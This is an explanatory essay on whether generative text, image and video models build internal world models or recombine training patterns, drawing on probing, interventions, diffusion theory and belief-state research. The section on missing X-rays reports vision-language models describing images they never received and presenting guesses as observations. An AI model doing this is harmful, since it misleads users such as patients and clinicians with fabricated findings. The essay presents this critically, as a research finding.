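# Whether generative models that describe imagined or unseen things model the world or only recombine training patterns

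## What it means for a model to report something it was not given

Generative models learn from large collections of text, images or video and produce new material of the same kind. Much of that material describes things the model never received. A chatbot can describe a room that nobody built. A medical assistant can describe an X-ray that the user forgot to attach. A video generator can return to a street after the camera has pointed elsewhere for ten seconds, and show the parked cars in positions that may or may not match the earlier ones. Researchers disagree about whether models produce these details from an internal representation of the room, the X-ray or the street, or by arranging familiar pieces of training data in a plausible way.

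Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of such a representation to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out actions on it. "World model" now has several meanings. Here it means an internal state that corresponds to the state of the thing described and from which the network computes its output. Companies also offer video generators as "world models", but the name is not evidence of whether they contain such a state. The rival explanation is recombination, in which the network produces new output by joining pieces or regularities of its training data without tracking the state of any one scene.

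### How the models produce output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes two steps. An attention step carries information from one token's position to another, and a small network (an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the running list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update for layer ℓ as

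h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h is the running list and h′ is the same list after the attention step has added its part. From the last layer's list the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Activations are the numbers a network computes between input and output each time it runs. They differ from its weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every prompt. If a model holds anything like a layout of a particular garden while it describes that garden, the activations are the place to look for it.

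A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. Usually, a separate network cuts the picture into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers, and places these lists beside the lists for the words. When there is no picture, the model still computes an answer, using the question alone. Training has to make it probable that the model will reply that no image has arrived. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), ordinary training does not do this because it never covers the response to a blank or unrelated image, and the model answers as if it had filled in the picture from the question.

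Most video generators work by diffusion. During training, engineers add random noise to real clips and train a network to estimate the clean clip from the noisy one. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of it according to the network's estimate, and repeats until a clear clip remains. *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (Chen, 2026) compares the noise to a cloud of gas particles that a force field pulls into a shape. A network that learned this field perfectly from its training samples would only return copies of them. Chen's smallest example has two training samples, the numbers +1 and −1. The perfect field pulls every particle to one of these numbers, but a real network learns a smoother field that lets some particles stop in between, which produces new samples.

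The same procedure extends to video. *Video generation models as world simulators* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that Sora, an early large video generator, compresses video, cuts it into patches that each cover a small area for a short time, and uses a transformer to remove noise from the patches. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) examines three generators in which attention spans the whole clip, so the frames before and after a camera movement are generated together. Generators that let a user steer the camera tend to produce a clip in successive stretches. In both cases, the visible output is pixels, and none of them show a cat that is outside the frame. If the generator represents the cat's location at that point, it does so somewhere in its internal state.

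### An invented garden, a missing X-ray, a cat out of view

When a model is asked to imagine a garden, no fact outside the text can make its description false. The description can still fail by ignoring the request, such as leaving the wall out of a walled garden, or by contradicting itself, such as mentioning three pear trees in the first paragraph and four in the last. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, points out that people also form models of imaginary worlds, such as those of fantasy novels, and reason with them. So the lack of a real garden does not rule out a world model of one. A consistent description does not prove that the model has one, because a language model takes its own earlier text as input at every step and can copy "three" from the first paragraph.

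If a model is asked to "describe the attached X-ray" and nothing is attached, the right answer is that no X-ray has arrived. A description of a shadow on the left lung is wrong even if the patient turns out to have one, because it presents a guess as an observation. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call this behaviour a mirage and distinguish it from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a task it has otherwise understood correctly. In a mirage, the premise itself is false, and the rest of the conversation builds on it. They found high rates of mirages in every leading model they tested. *Mirage Probes* (2026) tests for mirages by running the model on the image and the question, then on the question alone, and checking whether the second answer still reads like the description of a picture.

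A camera shows a cat walking towards an open door, turns to a bookshelf, and turns back four seconds later. In real footage, the cat was somewhere the whole time, and a second camera could have recorded it. In a generated video, no cat exists, but the earlier frames and the ordinary behaviour of cats and floors allow only some continuations. For water running into a glass, the equivalent constraints allow almost exactly one. Facts about a scene that are settled but not shown are called hidden state.

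Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, set three requirements for correctly showing what happened out of view. The process must have continued, the change must obey physics, and whatever had no reason to change must look as it did before. A cat frozen in mid-step fails the first requirement, a cat on the ceiling fails the second, and a grey cat that has turned orange fails the third. The video generators in their tests seldom met all three. OpenAI's report on Sora had made the weaker claim that people, animals and objects often persist after they leave the frame. Persistence is enough for modelling a parked car, but to model a walking cat, a generator needs the internal state that *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) calls for, one that "keeps evolving over time, decoupled from observation".

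The wording of a report does not show which standard to judge it by. "The grey cat is by the door" could be a line from an invented story, a false claim about a photograph the model never received, or a prediction about an animal off camera. An experimenter has to know which it is before scoring the sentence.

### Why fluent detail cannot decide the question

Suppose the camera has been away from a room and a model produces this sentence: "The cat is asleep on the blue armchair, one paw over the edge." One system could produce it by registering the cat's jump onto the chair, storing that location while the camera was elsewhere, and then retrieving it. Another could produce it because its training text contains many cats asleep on armchairs and the word "blue" was in the question. The sentence is the same in both cases and may be true in both. The detail about the paw doesn't help distinguish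 them. In a human witness, a small concrete detail suggests that the person was looking, but written descriptions contain so many such details that a model can easily supply one without having observed the cat.

Asadi and colleagues met the same difficulty in practice, because the visual descriptions in the models' reasoning were not noticeably different with or without an image. A high score doesn't show that a system models the world either. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a formal definition of a world model and give the example of a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences. The program makes no mistakes, but they see little use in calling the table a model of the game. The dispute is about how a system produces its output, so some of the evidence has to come from inside the system.

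### A ball behind a screen

A simple example shows what looking inside involves. A straight track runs from mark 0 to a wall at mark 60. A ball passes mark 20, moving toward the wall at ten marks per second, and a screen hides it from there on. Five seconds later it would be at mark 70 if there were no wall, but it bounces off the wall without losing speed, so it is at mark 50.

A tracking system keeps one number for the ball's position and updates it every second: 30, 40, 50, 60, 50. A recombining system stores old trials. It finds two in which the ball also started from mark 20, at nine and eleven marks per second, and ended at 55 and 45. It averages those two final positions and also gets 50.

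Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022), in *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, built a real task of this sort. Humans and monkeys moved a paddle to catch a ball that spent roughly the last 0.9 seconds of its path behind a screen. The ball's starting position and velocity determine where it will come out, so a participant could either follow it moment by moment or work out the end point in one step.

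A **probe** is a simple function that researchers train to read a chosen fact from activations. For the ball, they would run a network on many trials with different starts and speeds, record its activations while the ball is hidden, and fit a weighted sum,

position ≈ w·h + b,

where h is the list of activations and the fitting procedure chooses the numbers w and b. Then they would try the probe on fresh trials. The function has to be simple, because a complicated one might work out the position by itself. As a further check, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success reflects the probe's own capacity.

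Even a simple probe can mislead. Until the ball reaches the wall, its position after three seconds is the start plus three times the speed, a weighted sum that a probe could compute without the network. Researchers therefore train the same probe on the raw input, as an **input baseline**, and compare the results. Before any ball has bounced, the baseline does as well as the probe on activations, so the probe's accuracy is not evidence about the network. After four seconds the faster balls have bounced and the slower ones have not, and no single weighted sum of start and speed fits them all. If the probe on activations still reads the position accurately, the network has computed the effect of the bounce. The recombining system holds only the input and old final answers, so a probe on it would have little more information than the baseline.

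Kneifl and colleagues made this comparison with simulated videos. At the heaviest noise level they measured, a probe on the generators' input did no better than chance, while a probe on the activations already recovered how a ball was rolling. Conditional probing is a stricter variant that compares a readout of the baseline alone with a readout of the baseline and activations together. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) uses the model's own current estimate of the clean output as the baseline, which is a stronger baseline than the noisy input.

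All of this shows only that information is present. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) names a main limitation, which is that the probe is separate from the network, so the network may never use what the probe finds. Researchers can test for use with an **intervention**, in which they change activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. After three seconds the tracking system's number is 50. If researchers overwrite it with 20 and change nothing else, the answer for second five should move from 50 to 40. If the answer stays at 50, the system probably wasn't using the number, though Barez and colleagues caution that a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network can produce the same result. A garbled answer shows only that the change broke something.

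One kind of intervention, steering, pushes the activations along a chosen direction, often the probe's own w. Kneifl and colleagues steered along a probe's direction to make a generated ball roll the opposite way. Another kind, erasure, removes the part of the activations that lies along w, replacing h with h − (h·w / |w|²) w, to test whether performance suffers. Interventions do not always work, even when probes are accurate. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probe accuracy of at least 99.9% at every layer in one part of BAGEL, a model that handles both text and images, yet interventions on what the probes had found had no selective effect.

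Neuroscientists face the same limit. In *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri (2025) recorded 1,889 neurons in monkeys playing the ball game. One fixed weighted sum of the neurons' pooled activity followed the ball both when it was visible and when it was behind the screen. The recordings also revealed the ball's end point early in the trial, long before the ball got there. The researchers could not establish whether the monkeys used that early signal, because they had only recorded the activity and had not changed it.

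### Three views

On the recombination view, a model describes what it was not given by combining pieces and regularities of its training data, without tracking any particular scene. *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) explains the new pictures made by image generators as mosaics of local patches from the training images.

According to the world-model view, a network that predicts text or video well enough comes to represent what the text or video is about, and its reports draw on that representation. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever says that such a network learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world.

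On the third view, a model can both recombine training patterns and model the world, since a network could assemble the state of a scene from recombined parts and then compute its answers from that state. Benjamin Hoover, a machine-learning researcher at Georgia Tech and IBM, says in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025) that people also assemble things from what they have experienced.

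## The case that such reports only recombine training patterns

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument for the recombination view in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They argue that a system trained only on text, such as a language model, cannot learn what words mean, however much text it gets, because text does not contain the things the words refer to. It can learn which words tend to go together, and on this view it describes a garden by arranging such words.

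### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language. This relation is a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where E contains expressions and I contains communicative intents, the things a speaker wants to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. An intent can concern a real window or a hypothetical world, so the definition also covers imagined gardens.

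In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. O handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, and answers "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that when A mentioned ropes and nails. A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller say that O has nothing useful to offer at this point.

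The argument behind the story has three premises:

- A language model trains only on form.
- Meaning links form to something outside language.
- Form alone does not contain enough information to work out that link.

Bender and Koller wrote about GPT-2, an early language model that did train only on form. But vision-language models train on pictures together with words, and video generators train on footage. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from such data, so their argument mainly concerns models that learn from text alone.

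It is harder to judge whether form lacks the necessary information. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but with no record of what the programs do when run. They argue that it could not work out a program's output. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a model could learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Ordinary prose contains similar material, such as a recipe that describes what happens to an egg after ten minutes in boiling water.

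Even if all three premises are true, their conclusion is about meaning, and a world model in the sense used here requires less than meaning. Suppose A reports putting five coconuts in a hut, later reports eating two, and then asks B how many are left. O could answer by imitating similar exchanges or by keeping a running count. The count would be an internal state that corresponds to the contents of the hut, even though O has never seen a coconut. Bender and Koller argue that O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and answers, because people keep saying new things. But with a rule for counting, O could answer new questions like this one without having memorised them. Bender and Koller also accept that language models learn "some reflection of meaning", which could include a count.

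Bender and Koller's bear example is now dated. When they tried the question on GPT-2, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, though that alone does not show that they represent the situation.

Evidence that models take shortcuts gives the view firmer support. Bender and Koller cite a test in which BERT, another early model, did well at judging arguments until researchers added examples that negated one part of each argument. Its score then fell to chance, so it had probably relied on which words usually accompanied which answer. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a similar failure in a network trained to recognise skin cancer, which was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. In its training set, malignant lesions had more often been photographed next to one.

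### Parrots and later critics

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues, gave the view its most famous name. It describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. The paper denies that the text rests on communicative intent, a model of the reader's mind or "any model of the world", on the grounds that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine cannot do so. This is a reason to doubt the intent and the model of the reader, but it has little bearing on a model of the world, since a system can track the position of a chess piece without sharing thoughts with anyone.

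Bender and colleagues attribute the apparent coherence of generated text to its readers, who interpret language by imagining who produced it and why, even when nobody meant anything by it. That may explain why a vague paragraph seems thoughtful, but a generous reading cannot correct a wrong count of coconuts. The emphasis on intent has also met resistance in the humanities, where Startwords' *mapping latent spaces* points out that historians regularly find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins that never had a single author with a clear purpose.

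Bender (2024) repeated in a talk that a language model models "the distribution of word forms in text". *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, a later report in The Student Life on one of Bender's lectures, reports a stronger claim, that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", as with a Magic 8 ball. Taken literally, this goes further than the octopus argument, in which O predicts B's answers very accurately. Luck also cannot explain the new mathematical results that language models have produced. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a model that learns only to predict text is correct when the likely wording also happens to be true.

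The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus relies on more recent evidence in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. He responds to a finding by Asadi and colleagues that a model took first place on a chest X-ray benchmark without receiving any images. Marcus thinks the result shows that "something is deeply wrong", and he expects many jobs requiring visual understanding to be safe until researchers develop entirely new techniques. The result is good evidence that a model can produce a convincing answer about a picture from the question alone. It doesn't show what the model does with a picture, because a system could use an image when it has one and guess otherwise. The result may also reveal as much about the benchmark, whose questions evidently gave away many of the answers.

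Yann LeCun, another prominent critic, objects instead to learning from language alone. With the philosopher Jacob Browning, he wrote that a system trained only on language "will never approximate human intelligence". *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes this line and counts LeCun among the researchers who attribute the success of language models to "approximate retrieval" from memorised text. But he supports only part of the recombination view, since he does not doubt that neural networks can model the world. According to *A Survey* (2025), an overview of simulators and world models for robotics, he proposed V-JEPA, a system that learns abstract representations of video by predicting the missing parts. In a 2022 survey, researchers in language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

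### Images as patchworks

Researchers can state the recombination view of image generators mathematically and test it on individual images. Kamb and Ganguli asked why diffusion models produce new images that make sense, when a model that learned perfectly would only reproduce its training images. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, and identified two properties that prevent perfect learning.

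Locality means that what the network computes for a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood around it. Shift-equivariance means that if the input shifts, the output shifts in the same way. A network with both properties treats a patch identically wherever it appears.

Suppose the noising process has shrunk the clean image by a factor a and added noise with variance 1 − a². The best estimate of the clean value at pixel p, using only its neighbourhood N, is

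D(p) = Σ_u W_p(u) · u(p), with W_p(u) ∝ exp(−|x_N − a·u_N|² / (2(1 − a²))).

Here x is the noisy image, the sum runs over all training images u, and the weights W add up to 1. The estimate is a weighted average of training pixels, with the most weight on images whose patch at that place resembles the noisy patch. At each step the program moves the pixel towards the estimate.

If the neighbourhood is the whole image, all pixels share the same weights. The training image closest to the noise gets the most weight, which pulls the noisy image closer to it and raises its weight further, until the result is an exact copy of that training image. If the neighbourhoods are small, the same feedback runs separately in different regions, so the result can contain pieces of different training images.

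Suppose a training set has one black image, with every pixel at −1, and one white image, with every pixel at +1. Suppose also that a is 0.6 and each neighbourhood contains nine pixels. If the nine noisy values around a pixel in one corner add up to +2, the white image gets about 98% of the weight there, and the estimate for that pixel is 0.95. If the values around a pixel in the opposite corner add up to −2, the estimate there is −0.95, so the first corner turns white and the second turns black. A network that used the whole image would base both estimates on the same total, so both corners would turn the same colour.

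If the image is split into four patches that settle independently, each can become black or white, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patchworks. Two of them are the training images and 14 are new. Shift-equivariance adds no new images here, because all black patches are alike, as are all white ones. If the training images were two photographs with eight different patches in total, shift-equivariance would let any patch appear in any of the four positions, giving 8⁴ = 4,096 arrangements. Without locality, it would only allow shifted copies of whole training images.

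In Kamb and Ganguli's full theory, every pixel has a neighbourhood, and these neighbourhoods overlap, which rules out some arrangements. With three-by-three-pixel neighbourhoods in the black-and-white example, every pixel in a finished image must have the majority colour of its neighbourhood, so a single white pixel on a black background cannot survive. The number of possible images still grows exponentially with image size.

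To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. They used small images of digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces, and adjusted only the size of the neighbourhood, which shrinks as the image becomes clearer. For the best-matched network on each dataset, the median r², a measure of agreement where 1 is a perfect match, was between 0.90 and 0.96. The formula also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide, so the computation for one leg doesn't take account of how many others there are. Researchers have similarly proposed that networks that play Othello can be understood as collections of local rules.

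### From small networks to large transformers

This is strong evidence about small convolutional networks, but most current image and video generators use transformers, in which attention can connect any two parts of a picture. When Kamb and Ganguli applied their unchanged formula to a network with added attention layers, its predictions had a median r² of 0.77 on 100 images of everyday objects. A formula that could only copy whole training images reached 0.48. In many cases, the network seemed to turn the patchwork the formula predicted into a recognisable object and smooth out the background.

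Later work has extended the theory mostly within its original limits. *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (2025) adds a single attention layer at the end of the network and finds that, on a toy dataset, this makes the patchwork far more consistent across the image. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to models that work with discrete symbols, but leaves attention to future work. The abstract of a talk by Kamb, *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, states that the theory also predicts the behavior of more powerful diffusion models early in their training. Fully trained models may work differently.

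Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026) examined large transformers directly in *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, letting the models use only a limited number of patches to restore each part of an image. When there was little noise left, patches chosen by attention for that particular image gave better results than any fixed rule. When there was a lot of noise, taking the nearest patches worked as well or better. They call retrieval by fixed rules a "restrictive description" of a trained diffusion transformer, and note that such a model has no access to its training images when it generates. The lack of access doesn't contradict the theory's predictions, since convolutional networks have no access either, but it does mean that whatever the network recombines must be stored in its weights.

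In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) restricted attention in two existing transformers, DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so that each image patch could draw directly only on its neighbours. Information could still travel further over several layers, so the restricted models were not strictly local. For much of the diffusion process they made nearly the same estimates as the originals, but the estimates diverged during a limited period when the model determines what kind of thing the picture shows. Zhang and colleagues point out that a golden retriever and a golden British Shorthair cat can have similar fur, so a model has to use a larger area of the image to tell them apart.

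The patchwork theory therefore describes fine detail in large transformers better than it describes the overall subject of a picture. Even if a network needs the whole image, it may not have a world model, because it could reproduce a common arrangement of head, body and legs the same way it reproduces fur.

### Balls that turn into squares

The pictures in these experiments each show a single moment, so they involve no hidden state. Video can test whether a generator follows what an object is doing. Commercial generators are hard to test this way because, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes, an apple may fall in a video only because the prompt said so. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training generators from scratch on simulated clips, without any text.

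The simplest clips show a ball crossing the screen at constant speed, and others show two balls colliding or a ball flying in a curve under gravity. The generator receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and produces the rest. Kang and colleagues measured each ball's speed in the generated frames and compared it with the simulator's. For the constant-speed clips, a model with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos had an average error of 0.012 when speeds and sizes were within the training range and 0.427 when they were outside it. The measurement method alone produced an error of 0.010. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A smaller model's error there was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

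To see what the models did instead of continuing the motion, Kang and colleagues trained one on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4.0), then tested it on speeds in between. The generated balls' speeds tended to drift towards the slow or the fast range. When the gap between the ranges was smaller, the model generated the correct motion for most speeds in the gap. The recombining system from the example of the ball behind a screen would behave similarly, since it has nothing suitable to average when even the closest trials are very different from the new case.

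In another test, the training videos showed only fast balls, some moving right and some moving left. Given a slow ball moving right, the model sometimes made it reverse direction, apparently because a leftward clip was the closest match. After training on red balls and blue squares, the model received the opening frames of a blue ball and immediately turned the ball into a square. It also turned red squares into balls, and there were no exceptions in 1,400 tests. By pairing other properties, Kang and colleagues found that the models matched training cases by colour first, then size, then speed, and finally shape.

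The failures outside the training range are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a model could track a ball's position and speed but have learned an update rule that works only for familiar speeds. It would then hold a state of the scene without a general law of motion, and the definition used here requires only the state. The shape test is harder to explain this way, because the first frames showed a ball and the model did not preserve the shape. But colour and shape always went together in its training data, so nothing in that data showed that a blue ball was possible.

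The same study also contains evidence of more flexible behaviour. Kang and colleagues built scenes from four of eight types of object, which gives 70 combinations, and tested models on ten combinations left out of training. People judged 67% of the videos physically implausible when the model had trained on 6 combinations, compared with 18% for 30 combinations and 10% for 60. A model trained on separate videos of balls colliding and of a ball bouncing off a wall could also generate a collision followed by a bounce. These videos recombine events from training, but the events have to fit the objects in the new scene, and copying the single nearest training video would not produce them.

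Newer systems have similar trouble with unfamiliar conditions. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested video models that predict the results of actions. When the amount of water was unfamiliar, the models generated believable pouring but the wrong fill level. The paper attributes such errors to heavy reliance on "appearance statistics". Part of the cause may be how a system represents a scene. In *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025), a simulator that represents scenes in three dimensions handled edited scenes unlike its training data, while a generator working with flat images did much worse. Learning from video can therefore produce more than image matching, at least when engineers build in a suitable representation.

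Kang and colleagues judged what the models had learned only from the videos the models produced, because they considered the models' internal knowledge inaccessible. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) is the most direct reply. It reports that a probe can distinguish physically plausible scenes from implausible ones using a video generator's internal states, even when the generator's own videos break the same physical laws. A network may therefore represent a ball's motion correctly even if the ball changes direction for no reason in the video it produces.

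## The case that such reports draw on a learned model of the world

Supporters of the world-model view argue that good prediction requires tracking things that are out of sight. Suppose a network receives only partial observations of a process, such as sounds from the next room. If the hidden state of the room affects which sounds come next, a network that tracks it will predict better than one that ignores it. Training rewards better predictions, so it should favour networks that keep the information about the hidden state that helps predict future observations.

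### The argument from prediction, with a cat in one of two rooms

A cat is in either the kitchen or the bedroom, and a listener in the hall can see neither room. Each minute, the listener either hears the food bowl clink or hears nothing. The bowl clinks in 70% of minutes when the cat is in the kitchen and, because of draughts, in 10% of minutes when it is in the bedroom. After each minute, the cat has a 20% chance of changing rooms. This is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random with fixed probabilities and each state has its own probability of producing each observation.

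The listener starts with a probability of 0.5 for each room and hears a clink. Multiplying by the chance of a clink in each room gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the kitchen and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the bedroom. Dividing 0.35 by the total of 0.40 gives a probability of 0.875 that the cat was in the kitchen. The cat may then have moved, so the probability that it is in the kitchen in the second minute is 0.875 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.725.

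The second minute is silent. Multiplying each room's probability by its chance of silence gives 0.725 × 0.3 = 0.2175 for the kitchen and 0.275 × 0.9 = 0.2475 for the bedroom, so the kitchen's probability falls to 0.468. Allowing for another possible move raises it to 0.481, and the chance of a clink in the third minute is 0.481 × 0.7 + 0.519 × 0.1, or about 39%.

If the silence had come first and the clink second, the same calculation would give a 0.674 probability of the kitchen and a 50% chance of a clink next. A listener who only counted clinks would make the same forecast for both orders, so at least one forecast would be wrong. The listener doesn't need to remember every sound, though, because the current probability of the kitchen contains everything that past sounds reveal about future ones. After 20 minutes, a table would need an entry for each of more than a million possible sequences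 of clinks and silences, while the listener would still need to remember only that probability.

The listener ends up with only a probability for the cat's location. If the bowl clinked equally often whichever room the cat was in, tracking the cat wouldn't help predict the sounds. A complete table would also predict the sounds as well as the single number does, so the argument shows what information a perfect predictor must have, but not what form that information takes. Supporters expect networks to learn something like the number because it takes far less space than the table.

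### Belief states inside transformers

A list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, is called a belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update after an observation x as

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**),

where η is the old belief state and T^(x) is a table of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i produces x and moves to state j. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is just the total. For a clink, the kitchen row is 0.56 and 0.14 and the bedroom row is 0.02 and 0.08. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), this gives 0.29 and 0.11, which become 0.725 and 0.275 after division by their sum, as before.

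Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences of the letters A, B and C, generated by a process with three hidden states. The letters seen so far determine how probable each state is, and these three probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For this process, the points for different sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The transformer received only the letters, but a linear map from its 64 activations to a plane reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually over training and also appeared for inputs the researchers had not used to fit the map. When they shuffled these points among the inputs and fitted the map again, every input landed near the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method doesn't create the fractal by itself.

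Their second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is random whatever the first one is, so remembering the first bit helps only in predicting the third. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and were much less closely related to differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept information that was useful only for later predictions, although it was trained only to predict the next token. This matters for a cat off camera, whose position may not affect the next frame.

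These processes had only three to five hidden states, and the researchers did not test whether the networks used the belief states or how they computed them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied the computation in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They found that attention in small transformers carries out a restricted version of the belief update, working on many positions in parallel instead of one after another. Their equations predicted the attention patterns in detail.

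Real scenes have many parts, which makes a belief state very large. Five objects with three possible states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, and a belief over all of them takes 242 numbers. Keeping a separate belief for each object takes two numbers per object, or ten in total, and loses no information as long as the observations don't link the objects. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five processes of this size running in parallel, with the five outputs merged into a single token at each step. Although nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five processes, the networks' activations came to occupy about ten dimensions. Even when the researchers linked the processes, so that separate beliefs were somewhat less accurate, the networks learned separate beliefs first.

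Natural language is harder to test because nobody knows its hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a known hidden state. An existing language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea steered it, at every token, along one of eight unrelated directions arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours.

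Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the text alone. A probe on its activations identified the active direction for 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for an ideal observer that knew exactly how the steering worked. The probe recovered the ideal observer's full belief state with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction in recent words, and only the 0.08 difference reflects knowledge of how the direction moves. The models differed more clearly in how they arranged the eight directions. Of 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted the new model's activations best, but it did not stand out in the control models.

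Evidence from large models trained on real text is still thin. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that might together encode a belief state and found 13 candidates. In five of them, the combined position predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Steering also worked convincingly in only one of the five. That one seems to concern whether a text is written in the first or third person, which is very different from the layout of a garden. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

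### What success at a task requires

Another line of argument starts from what a system can do and works back to what it must know. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions. By a world model they mean an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume that:

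- the world has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the transition probabilities never change, and the agent always has at least two actions;
- the agent sees the complete state of the world;
- for every goal with up to n successive steps, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

Under these conditions, anyone can reconstruct the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

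√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.3. The agent must pull it 100 times, and its first move commits it to a bet that the door will open either at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent bets on "more than k" when k is 10 and on "at most k" when k is 50. It switches when k is near 30, which reveals that the probability is about 0.3. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and to about 0.007 for 10,001 steps.

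Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They recovered the transition probabilities accurately from agents that did well on average, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

The theorem covers less than the paper's title suggests. The paper proves that an agent pursuing only immediate results can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The theorem does not show that the agent computes its choices from an internal state, and it applies to a chatbot describing a garden only if the chatbot could also achieve many long-range goals in that garden. It also assumes that the agent sees everything in its world.

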